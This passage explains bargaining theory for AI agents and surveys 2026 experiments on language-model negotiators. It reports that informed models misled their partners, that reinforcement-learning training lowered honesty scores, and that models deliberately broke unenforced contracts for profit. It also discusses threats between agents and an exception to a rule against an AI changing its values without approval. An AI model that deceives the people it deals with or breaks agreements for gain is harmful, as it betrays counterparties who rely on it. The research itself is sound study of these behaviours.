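In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the unequal games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA agents also clashed in the concert game, because separate training runs had settled on different efficient outcomes. So agents can end up with incompatible norms even if no designer chose those norms. In the unequal coin game, some agents also mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for defection and punished it.

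As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seemed to follow a different function from its own, the agent picked again at random from the set. It punished only behaviour that no function in the set could explain. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If A accepts both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules while B accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky, they always use B's rule. A's designer would therefore rather remove Kalai-Smorodinsky from A's set, and if both designers reason this way, the agents are back to insisting on different rules.

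### Accepting less without rewarding unfair demands

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a way to be flexible without inviting exploitation in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). An agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than it would under the fair deal.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times. Each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose an agent considers (12, 12) fair and its partner offers (9, 14), with the agent's own payoff first. The agent should refuse, even if this leads to (8, 8), because otherwise partners that can read its code will offer it nothing better.

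If the partner sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair, accepting it would still reward the partner for holding that belief. But the agent can safely accept (10, 11), because the partner gets 11 instead of the 12 the agent considers fair. The partner can accept it too, because the agent gets 10 instead of the 11 the partner considers fair. Both do better than they would by defecting.

To find such a compromise, each agent lists outcomes, starting with its idea of a fair deal. Yudkowsky gives the sequence (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), again with the agent's own payoff first. Each step is more unfair to the agent than the last and also lowers the other's payoff. The agents settle where their lists meet. If the lists don't meet before one side's terms become too unfair, the negotiation ends in disagreement.

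An agent that adopts a more self-serving idea of fairness only pushes the meeting point further down, while one that becomes too lenient invites others to exploit it. The steps must also leave the other agent worse off even after it has used its outside options. For example, offering a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price does not penalize the buyer if it can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

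Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has some "magical" definition of the fair deal. The rest of the method needs no common scale for the agents' utilities, because it compares each agent's utility only with that agent's utility under another outcome.

The schedulers' lists start at (7, 3.5) for A and (5.83, 4.08) for B, so any point where the lists meet must give A less than 5.83 and B less than 3.5. Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky with a version that removes the extra penalty and gives each agent what the other considers fair for it. This produces (5.83, 3.5), which is at least as good for both agents as any point where the lists could meet. The schedulers can reach it by running Q with probability 35/48, running R with probability 9/48, and leaving the cluster idle with probability 4/48, so they lose one night in twelve to their disagreement instead of every night.

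Without a penalty, though, A's own utility no longer depends on what it considers fair for B. A could claim that B deserved only 1 unit and still get 5.83, so it could threaten B without losing any utility. An agent with even a slight wish to harm B would do so. Even a small penalty for each further demand would give A a reason to be moderate.

### Refusing some offers at random

Suppose A doesn't prepare a list and just offers the Nash lottery. B can still follow Yudkowsky's principle by accepting with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 7 × 5/6 = 35/6, which is what it would have got by offering the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery. B can do the same for any other offer:

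| A's offer | Probability that B accepts | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, (5.83, 4.08) | 1 | 5.83 | 4.08 |
| Nash, (7, 3.5) | Just under 5/6 | Just under 5.83 | Just under 2.92 |
| Q, (8, 3) | Just under 35/48 | Just under 5.83 | Just under 2.19 |
| P, (10, 0) | Just under 7/12 | Just under 5.83 | 0 |

If A cares only about its own utility and knows B's policy, it offers the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery, and B never has to refuse. If A keeps to its own idea of fairness and offers the Nash lottery, the cluster stays idle about one night in six. A then expects about 1.17 units less than if B always accepted, and B about 0.58 less. If B makes the offers and A uses the same policy, A accepts the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery with a probability just under 6/7, and the expected utilities are about 5 for A and 3.5 for B. In both cases, Armstrong's compromise is at least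 as good for both agents.

A comment under Yudkowsky's post adds that the penalty has to allow for partners that are easier to exploit. Suppose A can't tell which partner it faces, and 10% of them always accept the Nash lottery. If the others accept with probability just under 5/6, A gains by insisting on 7. To remove this incentive, the others have to lower their acceptance rate to about 81%. The cluster then stays idle more often if A insists anyway.

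The main objection is that the policy amounts to punishment. Once A has offered the Nash lottery, B loses 3.5 units by refusing. Refusing helps B only if the prospect of refusal changes what A offers, which is also how threats work. One commenter called Yudkowsky's penalty "pure blackmail", given that Armstrong's version was available.

B could reply that its refusal leaves A no worse off than if they had never negotiated, whereas a threat such as locking the storage pushes the other agent below that level. The difference is real, but it doesn't settle who is acting unfairly. B believes it is refusing to reward an excessive demand, while A believes that 3.5 is all B deserves and that B is destroying value to get more. A smaller penalty is better for both agents if both are sincere, but a larger one makes sense when an agent suspects that its partner has made up its standard of fairness.

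The policy also brings back the race to commit first. If A has already bound itself to the Nash lottery, B does better by accepting every time, so B must commit to its refusals before A commits to its offer.

### Improving on failure without agreeing on fairness

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, however that bargaining would have gone. For example, two countries about to go to war over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither has to give up its claim or agree on a fair border, and they avoid the damage a war would do.

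Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which studies players who leave a game to representatives. The players trust their representatives' skill but don't assign probabilities to how they will play. They look for new instructions that they can tell are better for everyone without those probabilities, such as limiting the representatives' options or changing the utilities they assign to outcomes. Surrogate goals, which Oesterheld first proposed in unpublished work in 2016, are an early example. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete under specific assumptions about how the representatives play, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

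Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. The second player also has the option to concede, which gives (8, 0) whatever the first does. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so they assume that it never happens. The players now agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to let the two slips determine what they do:

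| First player, second player | Original game | Game with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Dare, swerve | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Swerve, dare | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Swerve, swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

For example, if the slips show "dare" and "swerve", the second player concedes and the first transfers 3 units to it, which changes the payoffs from (8, 0) to (5, 3). If both slips show "dare", a lottery makes both players dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

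Each number in the last column is half the original number plus 2.5. The new game is therefore a rescaling of the old one, and agents with expected-utility preferences have the same reasons to choose each action as before. If they choose as before, every result is at least as good for both players as it was in the old game, regardless of which player would have given way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes that once players have removed options that are always worse than another, they play games with the same structure in the same way.

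This method can't improve the schedulers' demand game. Two of the game's possible results, (7, 3.5) and (5.83, 4.08), are already efficient, so a change that never hurts either agent must leave both results unchanged. A rescaling that leaves two of an agent's utilities unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so a clash must still give (0, 0).

Sauerberg and Oesterheld find more improvements by letting players destroy some of their own utility, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. Payments between players were especially useful in randomly generated games. With outside contracts, improvements exist in almost every game where the players' total utility can vary, but the schedulers have no money to trade with.

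The same idea could help the cluster's operator choose a bargaining procedure. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies someone who must choose which of several games others will play, and looks for choices that are better no matter how the players resolve their differences.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't require the new game to be a rescaling of the old one. Their programs keep the agents' original demands but try to replace an inefficient result. Each program contains a *default program*, which is how the agent would otherwise have bargained. The simplest version works like this:

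1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default program.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both renegotiating programs propose the same improvement on that result, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the original result.

If the assistants' default programs would insist on different meeting slots, both assistants could propose slot 3 instead. Each principal then gets a payoff of 1 rather than 0, and neither assistant lowers its original demand.

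DiGiovanni and colleagues allow agents to be wrong about each other, as long as each chooses the best program given its beliefs. They show that such an agent loses nothing by renegotiating if it is certain that the others won't punish it for doing so. That is, when no renegotiation takes place, the others' programs must treat a renegotiating program exactly as they would treat that program's default.

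The agents still have to propose the same improvement. In the cluster example, after a clash, A might propose the Nash lottery while B proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery, which repeats the dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement.

As a partial solution, each program can announce a set of acceptable improvements. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks a result from the overlap that no other result there improves on. The designers have to use the same rule, but choosing it is more like agreeing on a programming language than solving another bargaining problem, because they can achieve the same results with a different rule by changing the sets.

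The set of results each program accepts can depend on the other program. Suppose both assistants would accept a coin toss between slot 1 and no meeting, worth (1.5, 0.5), and the second would also accept slot 3, worth (1, 1). Neither result is better for both principals, so if the first assistant always included slot 3 in its set, the selection rule might pick slot 3 even though the first assistant prefers the coin toss. The first assistant should therefore include slot 3 only when it would otherwise get a result worse than slot 3.

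### The floor

The method guarantees each agent at least its lowest utility among the efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these lowest utilities the *Pareto meet minimum*. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries over them. The worst of these is slot 2 for the first principal and slot 1 for the second, and each principal gets a utility of 1 from its worst. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), which slot 3 provides.

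To secure the floor, each program adds outcomes to the set it would otherwise have announced. Each added outcome gives the program's own agent at least the larger of its floor and what it would have got anyway, and gives the other agent exactly the larger of those two amounts for that agent. After a clash over the meeting, the first assistant adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the second adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so (1, 1) is the only outcome both add.

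The other agent has little reason to bargain harder in response, because the additions give it no more than it could have got by conceding completely. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's, but it compares the fallback with conceding completely instead of with a fair deal. The agents therefore don't need an idea of fairness, but the guarantee is weaker.

The proof also needs some assumptions:

- Each agent is certain that others won't punish its use of these programs.
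- Each agent is certain that if it adds only the outcomes just described, the other will change its own set at most by adding some of the same outcomes.
- If the agents add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the one the selection rule would have picked, the rule's new choice is at least as good for both.
- Between programs with equal expected utility, each agent prefers the one that accepts more outcomes.

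In the cluster, the efficient outcomes run from R through Q to P. A's lowest utility among them is 0, at R, and B's lowest is 0, at P. The floor is therefore (0, 0), which is no better than disagreement. Each agent's additions all give the other exactly 0, and the only outcome common to both sets of additions is the idle cluster. The agents might still agree on something better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

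The guarantee becomes useful if failure would be worse than an idle cluster. Suppose that after a breakdown A would lock the storage and B would cut the data feed, giving payoffs of (−4, −2). These threats don't change the efficient outcomes, so the floor is still (0, 0), which is 4 units better for A and 2 better for B than a breakdown. The floor would rise if each agent got something under the other's favourite schedule. If P also ran a small job worth 1 to B, and R ran one worth 2 to A, the floor would be (2, 1).

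Repeating the process doesn't raise the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that even if the agents renegotiate for many rounds and both gain in every round, they may finish barely above the floor. Each may expect the other to offer almost everything in the last round, so each concedes only a tiny amount at a time.

### What remains unsolved

The proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to depend on this assumption, but the case where one agent commits first and announces its commitment still needs checking. That case matters because agents in a commitment race try to influence each other in this way.

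The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also be wrong. An agent that fears being exploited if it responds to every detail of another's program may respond only to a simple fact, such as whether the other renegotiates at all. It might then demand more from every agent that does. DiGiovanni also identifies a flaw in the published program. The program offers the floor to any program of the same kind, even one that bargains more aggressively, so a partner has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed this formally.

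Verification is also difficult because an agent has to check both what the other program does and how it would have responded to different programs. Otherwise the agent can't tell whether its offer to renegotiate has led the other to raise its demands.

Agents may also start with higher demands if they expect renegotiation to make failure less harmful. Suppose A would get −4 if bargaining failed, because both agents would carry out their threats. Insisting on 7 is then better for A than accepting 35/6 only if B yields with a probability above 89%. If A expects renegotiation to raise its payoff from failure to 0, the threshold falls to 83%. A will therefore insist in some cases where it would otherwise have yielded, and B may refuse to renegotiate for that reason.

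B could require A to make the same demands that A would make if B didn't take part in the improvement. A stricter condition requires A to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that B wouldn't take part. If A demands 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that B wouldn't, it meets the first condition but not the stricter one. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, agents may have to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments.

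Finally, an early commitment can rule out these improvements. If A's designer binds it never to sign a deal worth less than 7 to it, A can't later accept a smaller gain after a clash, even when the alternative is nothing. A safety rule can have a similar effect. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, so it can't adopt a surrogate goal if a war has killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone, and expects this to add very little risk of misalignment.

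## How closely do today's language-model agents fit the theory?

The theory assumes agents that rank lotteries consistently, pursue their preferences skilfully and can keep a binding agreement. Developers train language models to continue text and then to follow instructions, but do not design them to satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Companies have nevertheless begun to use these models in procurement and sales, and researchers have begun to test how they bargain.

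### Do the models have expected-utility preferences?

Suppose A's company replaces its scheduler with a language model and writes in the instructions that P is worth 10, Q is worth 8 and R is worth nothing. The model may then have both the preferences it acquired in training and those in the instructions.

Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences acquired in training. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, showed models two at a time, and asked which they preferred. A model may answer differently when asked again, so the researchers recorded how often it chose each option. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

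Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, suppose all spreads are equal and a model picks x over y 84% of the time and y over z 84% of the time. The formula then predicts that it will pick x over z about 98% of the time. If the model's preferences run in a circle, no choice of numbers fits them well.

More capable models fitted the formula better, and circular preferences almost disappeared in the largest ones. The researchers also included lotteries among the options and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This comparison tests the expected-utility rule because the fitted utilities came from how often the model chose each option, whereas for the schedulers we defined Q's utility by a lottery.

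The main doubts are about the questions put to the models. Models often favour an option because of its position in the prompt, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. A model that always picks the first option therefore counts as indifferent. They argue that a model expresses indifference this way when it has to choose, but a model that ignored the content of the options would give the same answers.

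Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed a lot with the format of the questions. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had a GPT model divide budgets. Its choices fitted a utility function better than human subjects' choices did, but the fit worsened when the researchers described the same choices differently. If a scheduler's ranking of Q depended on how the offer was worded, no single utility function would describe its preferences, and the other agent could gain by choosing the wording.

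*Utility Engineering* tested models up to the generation of GPT-4o. None of the 2026 bargaining experiments described below repeated that test on the newer models they used. They instead assigned preferences to the models, as a company would with its negotiator.

Language models don't always act on the preferences they are assigned. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five parties negotiate over five issues, with one party secretly trying to prevent a deal. Each party had private scores for the options and a threshold, which was its score if the talks failed. A party that cares only about its score should never accept a deal below its threshold. When GPT-5.4 Mini answered without reasoning first, 67.8% of its agreements broke this rule, compared with 14.7% when it reasoned first. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures were 45.9% and 0%.

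*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a milder departure from the theory in a sealed-bid auction where bidding one's true valuation is always a best strategy. In 30 trials with each of two models, one model bid exactly its assigned valuation every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close. The item still went to the right bidder in every trial, but the results show that a rule that makes honesty optimal doesn't guarantee honest reports from an agent that doesn't fully optimise.

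### Do they reach the Nash agreement when they bargain over money?

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model buy and sell groceries. Each buyer had a maximum price that was higher than the seller's minimum price. They bargained for up to six rounds, and in each round both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. As soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never traded, both got nothing.

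Each side's utility was its gain in dollars, so the Nash solution was the price halfway between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If those limits were $2 and $1 for rice, the price would be $1.50.

Five models each played 320 games, using ten products and four conditions that varied who knew the other side's limit. The table gives average shares of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits:

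| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

When both sides knew both limits, average prices differed from the Nash price by at most 7% of the surplus, and at least 97.5% of games in every condition ended in a deal. Individual prices may have been further from the Nash price, since errors above and below it would cancel out in the average.

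In the last two columns, the uninformed side got more than half of the surplus with every model. This contradicts the usual prediction that a seller who knows the buyer's limit should be able to hold out for a price close to it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, in which the uninformed side opens with an ambitious price and the informed side concedes towards it. The prediction is less exact for this game than for one with final offers, because both sides name prices simultaneously, but that doesn't explain why knowing more would leave an agent worse off.

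The informed models also tried to mislead their partners. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose minimum price was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated the informed models' honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means "misleading but technically true", 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means helpful even against the model's own interest. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models, so small differences between them deserve little weight. Misleading their partners did not win the informed models a larger share.

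#### What happens when developers train models to bargain?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if the negotiation failed. They used two training methods and tested the trained models against the untrained one.

In the condition used for training, trained buyers lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus. Trained sellers raised it by 35% of the surplus with one method and 47% with the other. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer was accepting losses. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, although the reward included no term for deception.

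When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices shifted towards the seller rather than settling on an even split, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In the conditions where only one side was informed, the two sides' combined gain fell by as much as 14% of the surplus. As in the demand game, both sides lose when their demands clash.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that training can also work against itself. They first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The table gives results against GPT-4.1 for products on which both sides could gain:

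| Stage | Smaller model's share as buyer | Smaller model's share as seller | Larger model's deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 32.5% | 97.3% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | Close to its level before training | 99.0% |

The models learned from imitation to hold out for better terms, but the larger model then failed to sell in half the cases where a deal was possible. Reinforcement learning restored the deals but removed most of the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward design. The models earned no utility reward for either walking away or accepting a loss, so they had no reason to prefer a sensible refusal to a bad deal. On products where no price suited both sides, the smaller model, when selling to o3-mini, made such deals 0.25% of the time after imitation and 6.5% after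 reinforcement learning.

The two studies used different rewards and opponents, so they don't establish a general effect of reinforcement learning on bargaining. They do show that rewarding an agent for profit isn't enough to give it the preferences a company intends.

#### Does it matter which model a company sends?

When both negotiators are copies of one model, their shares average out to about half across the two roles, so self-play can't show whether one model would do better than another. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament in which each of five models played both roles against every model, itself included. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all. Both sides could gain from a trade on 400 of the products, while no price suited both on the other 200. The seller posted a price, and then the two sides took turns for up to ten rounds.

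| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

(The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3, got 35.1% as a buyer and 49.6% as a seller.)

Nash assumed both sides were equally skilled, and this tournament shows how much that assumption matters. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price and then made large concessions, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer, it got the smallest share and made the fewest deals.

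Equal skill didn't guarantee an equal split either. When each model played against itself, the seller got 67.7% of the surplus with o3 and 51.5% with DeepSeek-V3. In Rubinstein's model, the advantage of proposing first disappears as delay matters less to the players. In these games, the model's habits determined how much the seller gained from naming the first price.

The instructions gave the models negotiating advice and told them to calculate their utility before accepting. With this help, they accepted losing deals in under 1% of the negotiations where both sides could gain. For products where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 as seller accepted a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, so a skilled opponent could still persuade it to take a losing deal.

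### What if there is no obvious common unit?

The experiments on groceries and other goods don't show how the two schedulers would choose between P, Q and R. When two agents divide money and each cares only about its own dollars, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all give an even split. A model that agrees to a nearly even split may be following any of these rules, or none.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the schedulers' problem. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn weights for the terms. The researchers scaled each agent's utility separately, from 0 for walking away to 1 for its ideal contract.

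Price could still serve as a common unit, because each agent's utility rises or falls in proportion to dollars. But neither agent knew the other's exact weights, and price accounted for only 17% of the buyer's utility on average. The agents could gain by trading one term for another, much as both schedulers do better with Q than with a coin toss between P and R.

In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition:

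| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's average utility | Seller's average utility | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Among completed deals, giving the seller information raised the buyer's average utility and lowered the seller's. If failed talks count as 0, informing the seller lowers its expected utility from about 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56. The rise in failures from 13 to 22 may partly be chance. But since walking away gave each side only the utility of the worst feasible contract, almost every failure was a loss for both.

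The models understood what their partners wanted. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract the negotiators' beliefs from their written reasoning, and found that by the middle of the talks, informed buyers had identified the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy. But when an agent moved towards what it thought its partner wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price as sellers who kept it.

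In 123 deals for the same type of car, the first price that either side proposed predicted the final price well, but the weights the agents placed on price barely did. Bargaining theory predicts the reverse, since the weights, unlike the opening price, are part of each agent's preferences.

In a second experiment, informing both sides made the contracts more efficient. Their average distance from the efficient frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053, with each agent's utility measured from 0 to 1. Their distance from the Nash solution barely changed, from 0.240 to 0.228. So the agents found some of the available gains but did not divide them as Nash's rule would.

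Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down what it would concede and what it wanted in return before making an offer. When both sides were informed, this requirement didn't make the contracts more efficient, and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Agents could write a sensible exchange for one turn but didn't coordinate exchanges over several turns.

Even these contracts provide only limited evidence about agents without a common scale. The experiment didn't test whether the agreement stays the same when one agent's weights are rescaled. It also didn't have the agents choose between rules that select different points, such as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

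### Can the models use binding contracts?

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies promises in a board game. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of that colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Each also has two green chips, for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

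The players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Without a contract, the player that made a promise can refuse to pay. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards, and on average they failed to make 32% of the promised payments. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures occurred because the player lacked the chips, not because it decided to break its promise.

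The researchers then let the players negotiate binding contracts before the first move. They compared two ways to write down which squares each player would pay for:

- In a programmatic contract, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payments. Both players had to accept the list, and the software then made the payments automatically. A player that couldn't pay lost all its points.
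- In a natural-language contract, the software kept the players' conversation. The judge reread it at every turn and decided whether it covered the proposed move.

On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with a programmatic contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a vaguer, natural-language contract.

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game. The players needed four payments, so they usually still needed further deals. They proposed only 1.4 such deals per game with natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 with programmatic contracts. When they declined a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% with programmatic ones. Players with natural-language contracts seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as sufficient.

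The players also made little use of their bargaining positions. On 40 of the boards, only one player could reach the goal alone. Without a deal, this stronger player could get 70 points and the weaker player 0, while together they could get 140. If they could freely transfer points, the Nash solution would split the additional 70 equally, giving them 105 and 35.

The game allowed only limited transfers, but the stronger player could still have asked for more help than it gave. Without contracts, no model reached an agreement on these boards that left both players better off than playing alone. Programmatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but brought the stronger player no significant gain. In 49% of these contracts, both players covered the same number of squares, as if they had equally good alternatives.

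Another type of contract, which let players promise points for reaching the goal, produced much less equal terms. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player received points from the other. So the form of a contract affected its terms, even though the players' alternatives to a deal stayed the same.

These results come from one run per board for every model except GPT-4.1. The models also included Llama 4 and two versions of Qwen3. Wyse and colleagues did not test newer models, which may interpret their own agreements more reliably. The points also provided a common unit, as money does.

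### Do they keep contracts that nobody enforces?

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models in these experiments. A customer and a caterer negotiated deliveries and payments over eleven weeks, with both sides' results measured in money. Prices could change, ingredients could spoil and deliveries could go missing. All nine combinations of models negotiated three times in each of six environments.

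The language-model agents agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts failed to benefit both sides. Uncertainty caused most of these failures. In the four environments with little or no randomness, all nine combinations of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only three combinations did.

The models could have added clauses for foreseeable problems, such as a smaller payment after a missed delivery, but none did unless the instructions suggested it. A simple program that gradually lowered its demands reached better contracts, even though it kept its information private. Agreement is a poor measure of success here because an agent can sign a contract that is worse for it than no deal.

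Sajja and colleagues also measured what happened after signing. They wrote 180 contracts and had the models carry them out against programs with known strategies. Including comparison runs, they ran 4,860 games. One program kept the contract unless its partner broke it first. Nothing in the game enforced the contracts, and the researchers instructed the models to maximise their utility.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games against the cooperative program, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It averaged 366 units of money, compared with 344 for a customer that kept the contract as long as the supplier did. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%.

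The models broke contracts about as often when a supplier had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as when the chance was 55%, so difficult terms don't explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 93.6% of customers' breaches appeared deliberate, compared with 55.6% of suppliers', so mistakes played a larger part in suppliers' breaches.

Breaking a contract for profit is consistent with the theory, because an expected-utility maximiser that cares only about money should withhold the last payment if doing so has no bad consequences for it. A supplier that foresees this should ask for payment before the last delivery or insist on a deposit. The experiment therefore supports the assumption that agents need binding commitments, and it counts against relying on a model's promise instead.

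Instructions can replace some of the missing enforcement. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But the models earned less, and with both instructions, suppliers earned substantially less than the program that kept its contracts. A company that cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, unless its partners can check them before signing.
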